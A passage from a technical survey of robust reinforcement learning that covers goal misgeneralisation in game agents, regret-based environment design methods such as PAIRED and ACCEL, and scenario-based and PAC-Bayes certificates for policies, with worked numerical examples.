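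Some theorems replace the factor SA with a power of the number of features that describe the problem. For ordinary MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² episodes. He warns that applying this rate to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. Lu and colleagues list follow-up work that extends robust learning to linear and more general function classes. To apply such a theorem to a neural network, an engineer would have to show that the network can represent the result of every robust update. Steier says this condition can rarely be checked even for ordinary updates. Training would also have to find a good enough fit, using data from the states that matter in the worst case.

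The uncertainty sets fit continuous physics poorly. Many simulators are deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. A chi-squared or KL set around such a simulator contains only that simulator, so robust training becomes ordinary training. A total variation set does contain other models, but they let the robot jump to any state with probability ρ. It also excludes small changes in physics unless its radius is 1, the maximum. Changing the friction from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the next state only slightly, but the total variation distance between any two different certain outcomes is 1. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the next state moves, can include this change. Wang and colleagues cite work on such sets but caution that results for one kind of set may not carry over to another.

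## Selecting training environments by regret

A policy can score well on average over P while pursuing the wrong goal when that goal and the intended one require the same behaviour in almost every training environment. The few environments where the goals require different behaviour barely affect the average, but the policy fails wherever such environments are common. Several methods try to prevent this by training on environments where the policy's estimated regret is high.

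### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the failure in a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

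An agent that ignores the coin still often touches it while moving right, so a test score means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding hazards.

In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't determined whether colour or shape mattered, just as the parcel robot's hadn't determined whether the glossy strip was varnish or oil.

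### A rare level in the training average

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise goal misgeneralization in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call one fully specified environment a level, and the unintended goal a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal has a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

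Suppose a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the other 1%. In deployment, the cheese is always elsewhere.

| Policy | Cheese in corner | Cheese elsewhere | Training average | Deployment average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

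Maximising the training average exactly would select the cheese policy. But if training only has to come within 0.01 of the best average, it can also produce the corner policy, which fails in every deployment level. As with the sim-to-real gap, a small average loss can come entirely from the levels that matter in deployment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general for returns between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best training average is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

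### Unsupervised environment design

In unsupervised environment design, the engineer specifies which features of a level can vary, and a second process keeps choosing their values to suit the current policy. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They argue against choosing the levels with the lowest return, as in worst-case training, because an unsolvable maze has the lowest return and teaches the policy nothing. Such a maze has zero regret, because no policy could do better there.

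Abdel Sadek and colleagues later observed this problem with a process that minimised return. For most training distributions, about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

The method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, trains a level generator and two policies. The protagonist is the policy for deployment, and the antagonist provides a standard of comparison. Each round has four steps:

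1. The generator proposes a level.
2. Both policies play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the antagonist and generator to raise it.

If faster solutions receive more reward, the generator's reward is highest for the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Levels therefore become harder as the protagonist improves. PAIRED's policies succeeded in 40% of trials in one hand-designed maze and 18% in another. Policies trained with domain randomisation never succeeded in the first maze.

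Prioritised level replay needs no learned generator. It draws random levels and stores those that seem most useful for training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed a robust version:

1. Choose at random, with fixed probabilities, whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one.
2. In a new level, run the policy and estimate its regret, but do not update the policy.
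3. In a replayed level, picked with a preference for high estimates, run the policy, update it and estimate its regret again.
4. Keep a fixed number of levels with the highest estimates.

The original version also updated the policy on new random levels, which Jiang and colleagues prove can weaken the result. If a share p of training uses replayed levels and returns span a range B, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium is within 2B(1 − p) of the minimum. With B = 1 and p = 0.9, the gap is at most 0.2. Updating only on replayed levels removes this gap.

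ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random edits to replayed levels and stores the edited copies that have high estimated regret.

### The equilibrium guarantee

These methods aim for a minimax-regret policy, whose largest regret over the available levels is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist is such a policy if the generator, protagonist and antagonist are in a Nash equilibrium, where none can improve its own score by changing alone, and if the generator and antagonist also cannot raise the regret by changing together.

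The maze example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both go to the corner, and the generator always puts the cheese there. If only the generator changes and moves the cheese, both policies score 0 and the estimated regret stays at zero. If only the antagonist changes and pursues the cheese, its return stays the same. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist has the wrong goal. The second condition excludes this equilibrium because the estimated regret rises to 1 if the generator moves the cheese and the antagonist pursues it.

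Abdel Sadek and colleagues then connect minimax regret to deployment. They assume a finite set of levels and a policy that observes the whole level. One policy can then be optimal in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is at most ε also has average regret of at most ε under any deployment distribution over those levels. In the maze example, ε = 0.01 guarantees success in at least 99% of deployment episodes. The bound does not depend on the share α. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return under every such distribution has a largest regret of at most ε.

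*SPADE* (2026) has a similar theorem for a system in which a designer creates executable environments for a reasoning agent. At every pure Nash equilibrium, the agent has zero regret in every environment that the designer can produce. The theorem's assumptions ensure that a single policy can be optimal in all of them.

The guarantee weakens when the policy cannot observe everything relevant. If both versions of the glossy strip are available levels, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them. A minimax-regret policy can then have a regret of 1/2 on every ordinary floor. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the bound. It equals the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. If deployment has only ordinary floors and one policy can reach zero regret on all of them, the term is 1/2.

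The ReMiDi algorithm in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) addresses this by solving a series of minimax regret problems. It keeps the policy's behaviour fixed on the levels the adversary has already chosen, then minimises the largest regret over the rest. It has to find a new equilibrium in each round.

### Experiments with rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, adapted from Langosco and colleagues, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, and opening a chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys early is useful, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

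The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL, which estimated regret in one of two ways. The practical estimate is the highest return so far in a level minus the policy's current average return there. The other uses the level's true maximum return, computed with a graph algorithm, in place of the highest so far. They then tested each final policy on 256 distinguishing levels.

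Policies trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, policies trained with any of the regret-based methods generalised correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training. Those trained using ACCEL with the true maximum generalised correctly in all three tasks at every positive share tested, including one level in 100,000. The policies that failed still performed well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had not generally lost skill.

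All methods used the same amount of experience for policy updates, but the regret-based ones also ran extra episodes to score levels and took about twice as long. In the dish task, domain randomisation with 7.5 times as many steps eventually succeeded at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods.

The advantage of regret-based selection over domain randomisation depends on the design of the task. The dish appeared in six layers of the mouse's input and the cheese in only one, which favoured the proxy goal. With one layer for each, domain randomisation was also fairly robust, even when levels that distinguished the two goals were rare.

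As distinguishing levels became rarer, every method eventually failed except ACCEL with the true maximum. Maps of the corner task also showed cheese positions that some trained policies could not handle. In the chest task, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

### Estimating regret

Calculating regret exactly requires the best achievable return, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes as intractable in complex environments. An estimate can miss levels where the true regret is high. Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in a certain maze. The highest return so far is 0, so the practical estimate is also 0, although the true regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the failure in the chest task similarly, since a policy rarely achieves a high return by chance in distinguishing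 levels.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual estimates of regret correlate with success rate instead of regret. As a result, much of the training takes place in levels that the policy has already mastered. They propose choosing levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in a level, which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. However, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability is zero in a solvable level that the policy has never solved. For the corner policy, learnability is zero in both kinds of maze, so it does not favour the distinguishing kind. The same paper describes FARR, a method that trains a separate policy to find the best return in each level it evaluates, which requires a lot of computation.

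*TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting transitions to a common estimate of regret, and claims a tighter bound on the estimation error. The printed proof does not establish this, because it uses only an upper limit on how much these errors contribute to regret and adds that limit to the estimate. If the limit is 0.3 and the true contribution is 0, the added term introduces an error of 0.3.

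### Training short of equilibrium

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* adds that it is hard to tell when training has reached an equilibrium, and suggests stopping when the measured regret plateaus. But measured regret can also plateau because the adversary has stopped finding high-regret levels.

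Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to approximate equilibria. If the policy is within ε of its best response and the adversary is within δ of the largest regret, the shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ. If the adversary gives the corner policy only mazes with cheese in the corner, δ = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Calculating δ requires knowing the largest regret over all levels, which the adversary failed to find.

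*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that high-regret levels may not help a policy learn at all, especially if randomness or hidden information makes the regret impossible to reduce.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs for each combination. The table gives average success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain that no method used in training.

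| Method | Random terrain | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Robust prioritised level replay | 45.9% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% |
| Hand-designed difficulty steps | 62.3% | 45.8% |

The hand-designed method raises the difficulty when at least half of the simulated robots on a terrain succeed, and it never estimates regret. No method was among the best on every robot and every set of terrains. Training on easy levels alone beat ACCEL on random terrain, but ACCEL did better on the held-out terrain, so easy levels do not fully explain ACCEL's performance. These results measure average success, not the largest regret, so they do not test the minimax guarantee directly. The version of the theorem without the extra term also requires information about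 the terrain ahead, which the controllers do not receive.

### Levels outside the generator's range

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. Deployment levels may lie outside the support of the original training distribution P, provided that the adversary can produce them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with no distinguishing levels in P. ACCEL failed when its edits could not move the cheese out of the corner, but succeeded when they could move it anywhere. Automatic domain randomisation has a similar limit, because it can widen a parameter's range but cannot add a parameter that the engineer left out.

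Policies sometimes generalise beyond the available levels in ways that no theorem predicts. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a CoinRun agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese to a small square around the corner of the maze, regret-based training sometimes produced policies that found it anywhere in the maze, while domain randomisation did badly for every size of square they tested.

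The guarantee also requires the reward function to be correct in the rare levels. If the engineer mistakenly rewards reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, a policy that goes to the corner has zero regret under that reward function, so an adversary that selects levels for high regret does not favour those levels.

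## Scenario certificates from sampled test environments

The guarantees for worst-case and regret-based training hold only if training reaches an optimum or an equilibrium, which is usually impossible to confirm for a neural network. Testing the finished policy in newly drawn environments does not require this. The resulting certificate applies to any policy, including one from a training method with no theory behind it.

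### The lowest result in N new environments

The simplest such certificate is the one from the 90 test floors. For a policy π fixed before testing, the engineer certifies J̃, the lowest exact result in N independent draws from P. The violation risk then satisfies

Pr{ r(π, J̃) > ε } ≤ (1 − ε)^N

Setting the right-hand side to η gives ε = 1 − η^(1/N), or equivalently N = ln η / ln(1 − ε). With 300 environments and 99% confidence, the risk is at most 1.5%. Lowering this bound to 0.1% at the same confidence takes 4,603 environments.

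Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022) prove a bound of this form in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, where N does not depend on the number of states or parameters. The proof uses only the ranking of the N results, so it holds whether each environment has one uncertain parameter or 900, as in one of their models. Larger models take longer to evaluate, however.

The risk averaged over all possible test batches is at most 1/(N + 1), which is much lower than the 99% bound. For 300 environments, this limit is 0.33%. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error ranges to a model's predictions, usually guarantees an average of this kind. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck et al., 2025) cites recent work that derives such guarantees from the same theory as the bound above.

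### Leaving out the worst results

The lowest result can be far below typical performance. Suppose the engineer tests the parcel robot's Steady policy on 300 floors, 15 of which are oily. The certified level is then 0.20, although the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time on each of the other 285 floors.

The engineer can instead discard the k lowest results and certify the lowest one that remains. The risk at this level exceeds ε only if at most k of the N draws landed in the worst share ε of environments. Therefore

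Pr{ risk > ε } ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments out of N. With k = 15 and 99% confidence, the certificate for Steady becomes a level of 0.80 with a risk of at most 8.7%. The true risk is 5%.

This calculation requires the engineer to choose k before seeing the results. An engineer who sees the results first and then discards exactly the oily floors has fitted k to the data. Dividing η by N, as Badings and colleagues do, makes the bound hold for every k at once and raises it from 8.7% to about 12%.

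No correction is necessary if the engineer fixes the level at 0.80 in advance and counts the floors that fall below it, because this count follows an ordinary binomial distribution. Badings and colleagues apply their correction in this case too, so their bounds are looser than necessary. In one of their examples, 20 of 100 sampled environments violate a fixed requirement. They conclude with 90% confidence that at least 65.4% of all environments satisfy it, whereas the standard binomial limit gives about 74%.

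### Optimising on the same samples

The bounds so far assume that the policy did not depend on the test environments. In a 2006 paper on control design, Calafiore and Campi developed the scenario approach for the case where an engineer optimises a design on the samples themselves.

Suppose the engineer tunes the robot's speed to maximise its lowest success probability across N sampled floors. Higher speeds cause skids on slippery floors, and lower speeds cause missed deadlines on thick carpet. At the best speed, the worst slippery floor and the worst carpet typically give the same success probability. These two floors are called support constraints because removing either would change the solution, while removing any other floor would not.

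A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. The example has two variables, the speed and the level to be certified. If N + 1 floors are drawn and one is held out at random, the held-out floor can violate the solution for the other N only if it is a support constraint of the problem with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 floors are support constraints, so the average risk is at most d/(N + 1).

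Lützow and colleagues restate the general theorem, which also allows for k discarded samples:

Pr{ risk > ε } ≤ C(k+d−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to k + d − 1

For a fixed policy, the certified level is the only variable, so setting d = 1 gives the earlier formulas. The next table shows how the bound grows with d for 300 samples, 99% confidence and no discards.

| Decision variables | Risk bound |
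|---|---|
| 1 (fixed policy) | 1.5% |
| 2 (one tuned speed) | 2.2% |
| 10 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 40% |

With two variables, using the same floors twice loosens the bound only slightly. With ten variables, the engineer needs about 1,230 floors instead of 300 to match the 1.5% bound of a fixed policy. A neural network has many more weights than there are test environments, and its performance is not a concave function of those weights, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it.

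One way to avoid this problem is to optimise only a few parameters on the samples. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use the scenario problem to fit only a linear boundary between safe and unsafe states in a compressed encoding of camera images, leaving out the policy's weights. They then train the policy further on states near the boundary. For a simulated four-legged robot, their lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safety violation are 9% and 18%, compared with 20% and 45% for a standard algorithm.

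The printed formula for the risk cannot be correct. With one parameter and no observed violations, it gives a risk of zero for any number of samples N, even one. A term of ln(1/δ)/N appears to be missing, where δ is the chance that the bound fails.

### A different strategy for each environment

Badings and colleagues certify how often an environment has a satisfactory policy. They model a drone that must cross a valley with obstacles in wind that varies from day to day. For each of 5,000 sampled wind conditions, they compute the best strategy for that condition and check whether it reaches the target with at least 90% probability. With uniformly distributed wind, they conclude with 99.99% confidence that such a strategy exists on at least 90.6% of days. When northbound wind is twice as likely as other directions, the figure drops to 77.0%.

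These figures apply only if the drone's operator observes θ on the day and computes a new strategy for it. Rickard and colleagues showed the difference this makes on a similar drone model, using 200 samples, which gives a risk bound of 5.6% at 99.999% confidence. When they computed a strategy for one sampled wind condition and tested it in another, it fell below the certified level in 75% to 80% of cases, compared with only 0.2% to 0.3% when they recomputed the strategy for every condition.

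A certificate of existence can still help an engineer decide whether the drone itself is adequate. It also helps show the limit of what training can achieve, since no single policy can do better in any environment than the best policy for that environment. Schnitzer and colleagues use the lowest of these best values across their test environments as an upper limit for any single robust policy.

### One policy for fully known environments

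Rickard and colleagues look for a single policy that works in every sampled wind condition without observing the condition. They know each sampled environment's transition probabilities exactly and use all 200 samples for optimisation. With thousands of states, the policy has far more than 200 decision variables, so a bound based on d would be useless. They instead use a 2022 theorem by Garatti and Campi, whose bound depends on the number of support constraints counted after the optimisation. For a single policy, Rickard and colleagues count the sampled environments that tie for the worst result.

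For the three wind distributions, the risk bounds are 24.5%, 44.0% and 16.3%. In new wind conditions, the policies fell below their certified levels in 7% to 10% of cases. Across the other benchmarks, the bounds range from about 15% to 52%, except for one communication protocol, where the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

Reserving half of the samples for verification might have given a better certificate. With 100 fresh environments and the same 99.999% confidence, the simple bound gives a risk of 10.9%, which is lower than all three bounds for the drone. But the policy would have trained on only 100 environments, and its lowest result in the other 100 could be below the level that Rickard and colleagues certify.

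Their certificate also relies on a theorem that requires the policy to be optimal and unique, but they have not proved that their algorithm converges. If the algorithm stops early, a single environment may be the worst even though many others influenced the policy. The count of support constraints, and therefore the stated risk, would then be too low.

For the policies computed from independent transition intervals, the risk bound was 100% on every benchmark except a toy model. A sample counts as a support constraint here if it supplies the highest or lowest value of any transition probability, and in a model with thousands of transitions, almost every sample does so for at least one.

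### Environments known only from trajectories

On a real machine, or in a simulator whose code is not available, the engineer can only observe trajectories. Schnitzer and colleagues certify a policy in this setting by keeping training and verification separate. They draw 600 environments and use 300 for each. The method has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the first 300 environments with any method.
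2. In each verification environment, record trajectories and count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
3. Convert the counts into an interval for every unknown transition probability. The result is an interval MDP, which contains the real environment with probability at least 1 − γ.
4. Use robust dynamic programming to find the policy's lowest performance over all models in the intervals.
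5. Certify the lowest of the 300 values from step 4.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 unknown transitions and γ is 0.0001, so each interval may be wrong with a probability of one in ten million. If a transition occurred in 80 of 100 attempts, its interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.94. With 8,000 occurrences in 10,000 attempts, it runs from about 0.78 to 0.82. Schnitzer and colleagues narrow the intervals further by pooling the counts of transitions known to have the same probability, such as equal gusts of wind in different places.

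The intervals for the training environments do not need a guarantee, because the proof of the certificate uses only the verification set. Schnitzer and colleagues train with heuristic intervals, which tend to be narrower for the same data, and also try robust meta-reinforcement learning. A poor choice of intervals or training method can produce a bad policy but cannot invalidate the certificate.

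The simple (1 − ε)^N bound assumed exact measurements, but each of the 300 lower bounds can be wrong with probability γ. With γ = 0.0001, the probability that all 300 are correct is only about 97%, so a guarantee that required all of them to be correct could not reach 99% confidence. The theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allows for a few incorrect bounds and treats them as if they were discarded samples. It still certifies the lowest value, because nobody knows which bounds are incorrect. Their equation gives a risk of about 2.2% if it allows for one incorrect bound and about 2.8% if it allows for two. The published figure is 2.7%, so it is probably slightly looser than necessary.

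Reducing γ to one in a million would make all 300 lower bounds correct with a probability of 99.97% and return the risk bound to about 1.5%. In the example with 1,000 transitions, the intervals would be only about 15% wider when there are many observations.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the certificates on 1,000 further environments for each of six benchmarks. Five benchmarks had 300 verification environments, and the sixth, a model of the FireWire communication protocol, had 150. The table gives the published bounds at 99% confidence and the observed risks of the best policy for each benchmark.

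| Results discarded | Bound, five benchmarks | Observed risk | Bound, FireWire | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.2–0.5% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 1.6–3.2% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 2.6–5.7% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

Halving the verification set roughly doubles the bounds. The observed risks without discards are close to 0.33%, the average for the lowest of 300 exact results. Most of the gap between 0.3% and 2.7% therefore comes from requiring 99% confidence, because the bound also has to hold for verification sets that happen to miss the bad environments. Each bound in the table has a 1% chance of being false. An engineer who picks the most attractive of the three after seeing them has to allow for up to a 3% chance that the chosen bound is false.

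The estimation itself barely lowered the certified performance. For the drone, the certified success probability was 0.710, and the policy's true lowest value in the sampled environments was 0.711. But Schnitzer and colleagues used up to a million trajectories in each environment. The verification set therefore required up to 300 million flights, which would take about 570 years at a minute each, so the method in this form needs a simulator.

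Schnitzer and colleagues mention a simpler alternative, which is to estimate only the policy's success probability in each environment, without modelling the transitions. With 1,000 episodes per environment and γ = 0.0001, the engineer uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and subtracts about 0.07 from each observed success rate. The method takes 300,000 episodes in total and also works for neural networks with memory and for continuous states. Schnitzer and colleagues note that such black-box methods are typically limited to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Interval MDPs can also handle policies with memory, but the resulting bounds are overly pessimistic.

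A valid certificate does not imply a good policy. For a simulated vehicle that must stay in contact with its controller, the policy trained by meta-reinforcement learning received the same 2.7% risk bound as the others, but its certified success probability was only 0.0002.

### Covering every parameter value

A certificate based on random samples does not identify which environments violate it. To get a guarantee for every θ in a declared range, an engineer can cover the range with a grid, provided that J satisfies the earlier smoothness (Lipschitz) assumption, which limits how quickly J changes with θ. The engineer divides the range into cells, evaluates the policy at the centre of each, and subtracts the Lipschitz constant L times the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the cell. The lowest of these values is a lower bound on J for every θ in the range, and so for every distribution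 over it.

This works well for one parameter. Covering friction values from 0.1 to 0.8 at a spacing of 0.1 takes seven cells. With L = 3, the smallest constant compatible with the earlier figures for Steady, the engineer subtracts 0.15 from each result. With a spacing of 0.01, the engineer needs 70 cells and subtracts 0.015.

With ten parameters, each between 0 and 1, a spacing of 0.1 requires 10^10 cells. At one second per evaluation, testing them all would take more than 300 years, whereas a random certificate with a risk of 1.5% still requires 300 environments. The distance from a cell's centre to its corner is also larger, about 0.16 in ten dimensions compared with 0.05 in one. Even with L = 1, the engineer would have to subtract about 0.16 from every result.

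The value of L must also be justified. If changing a parameter by one unit changes each next-state distribution by at most c in total variation, the success probability over H steps changes by at most Hc, so L can be set to Hc. With H = 100 and c = 1, L is 100, and keeping the subtraction to 0.05 takes 1,000 cells for a single parameter. Justifying a smaller L would require more detailed knowledge of how the policy behaves. An estimate of L from samples does not give a guarantee, because the samples may miss the place where performance drops sharply.

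Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, approximate performance by a polynomial in θ. They fit the polynomial to sampled parameter values and use the scenario approach to bound how often its error exceeds a margin λ. Their models contain no choice of actions, so the method suits a fixed policy. A quadratic in ten parameters has 66 coefficients, and the margin brings the number of decision variables to 67. By the general theorem, about 8,700 samples are enough for the polynomial to be within the margin on 99% of parameter values, with 99% confidence.

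Unlike a single certified level, such a polynomial shows roughly where the policy does badly. But the remaining 1% of parameter values could be anywhere in the range, and the error there could be any size. The 1% is also measured under the distribution that the samples came from, which Liu and colleagues take to be uniform unless they specify otherwise.

### Independence, severity and reuse

Independent draws from P can be hard to arrange outside a simulator. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of taking a drone outside on a new day to sample the weather. Collecting the 4,603 environments needed for a risk of 0.1% would take more than twelve years at one per day, and the draws may not be independent because consecutive days often have similar weather.

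Dependence between samples can weaken a certificate considerably. If the parcel robot's 300 test floors come from ten buildings, and all the floors within a building are identical, the engineer has made only ten independent draws. The 99% bound on the risk is then 37% instead of 1.5%, and it applies to a newly drawn building.

A simulator can supply any number of independent draws, but they come from the distribution P the engineer programmed. The certificate therefore covers new simulated environments but does not account for errors in the simulator. If the deployment distribution Q differs from P, the bound holds under Q only with an added assumption about how far apart the two distributions are.

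Like the quantile objective, the sampling certificates do not limit how bad a violation can be. Steady's certificate, a level of 0.80 with a risk of at most 8.7%, still implies an average success probability of at least 0.913 × 0.80, or 0.73, because a success probability cannot be negative. When returns can be arbitrarily negative, as when the robot may damage itself or its surroundings, a certificate sets no lower bound on the average return.

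Reusing the verification set can also invalidate the certificate. Suppose the engineer tests 100 saved versions of a policy on the same 300 floors and certifies the version with the highest minimum. Each version has a 1% chance of a misleading result, and choosing the best one favours versions that were lucky. If the 100 versions were fixed before the tests, dividing η by 100 corrects for the choice and raises the risk bound from 1.5% to 3.0%.

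This correction fails if the engineer uses the results to train the policy further, because the next version then depends on the test floors. In the extreme case, the policy could learn to recognise all 300 floors, succeed on every one and fail everywhere else. To certify the new version, the engineer has to draw new floors or use a bound that allows for training on the test floors, such as a PAC-Bayes bound.

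## PAC-Bayes bounds for policies trained on a finite set of environments

A policy can score well on its N training environments by memorising them, so its training score may overstate its performance in new ones. Testing on fresh environments reveals the difference, but those environments could have been used for training. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the same environments for training and evaluation. It adds a penalty to the average loss on those environments, and the penalty grows the further training moves the policy from a starting point chosen beforehand.

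### Memorised levels in CoinRun and Procgen

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much agents memorised their training levels in the game CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for 256 million steps each, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The gap between training and test scores was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Agents did best when every training episode used a new level, about two million levels in all.

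With 500 training levels, L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, noticeably reduced the gap. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training improved test scores more than any standard regularisation method did.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. The usual protocol trains on 200 levels in easy mode and 500 in hard mode. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), PPO, a standard training algorithm, shows a significant generalisation gap in all 16 games.

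Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared agents' scores on training and held-out levels with those of a policy that acts at random. In the game heist, agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels scored 6.94 on those levels, where random play scored 3.54. On 100 held-out levels, the score after 8 million steps was 2.88, statistically indistinguishable from the 3.15 of random play, and training for 25 million steps brought no improvement. In five of the eight games tested, however, agents clearly beat random play on held-out levels. Most of these runs lasted 8 million steps instead of the usual 25 million.

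### The bound and its terms

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) adapts a bound from supervised learning by treating each environment as one training example and the cost of a whole episode as the loss on that example. The cost must lie between 0 and 1. For the parcel robot, it could be 1 for a failed delivery and 0 for a successful one.

The bound applies to a probability distribution over policies, such as a normal distribution over the weights of a neural network. The engineer chooses a prior distribution W₀ before seeing the training environments. Training then produces a posterior distribution W, which may depend on those environments in any way. Let ĉ(W) be the average cost over the N training environments and over policies drawn from W, and let c(W) be the corresponding average over all environments under P. If the N environments are independent draws from P, then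 with probability at least 1 − η

c(W) ≤ ĉ(W) + √( [ KL(W‖W₀) + ln(2√N/η) ] / (2N) )

Majumdar and colleagues use δ instead of η. KL(W‖W₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior W from the prior W₀. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as W concentrates on policies that were unlikely under W₀. The logarithmic term loosens the bound as the required confidence increases.

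With N = 1,000, KL = 10 and η = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75. The penalty is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.097, so a training cost of 0.05 gives a certificate of 0.147. With a KL of zero, the penalty would still be 0.066. With 10,000 environments and a KL of 10, the penalty drops to 0.032.

A finite set of policies shows where the KL term comes from. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 50 policies and training selects one of them. The KL is then ln 50, or about 3.9. Adding this to the logarithm has the same effect as dividing η by 50, which is the correction for choosing the best of 50 policies on the same test floors. If training instead spreads the probability evenly over the better half of the policies, the KL term is smaller, at ln 2, or about 0.7, because the resulting distribution is closer to the prior.

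The square-root formula is convenient for training, but a tighter version exists for the final certificate:

kl(ĉ‖c) ≤ [ KL(W‖W₀) + ln(2√N/η) ] / N

where kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The certificate is the largest c that satisfies the inequality. In the example it is 0.104 instead of 0.147. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) also uses this form, because it is tighter than the alternatives when nothing more is known about the data distribution.

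The bound holds for every posterior at once, so it is valid even if training does not reach an optimum. The prior does not have to be accurate, since a poor prior only weakens the certificate by making the KL term large. But the certificate is invalid if the prior is chosen after looking at the N environments.

### PAC-Bayes control

Majumdar and colleagues use the bound as the training objective:

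1. Fix a prior over policies.
2. Run candidate policies in the N training environments, usually in simulation, and record their costs.
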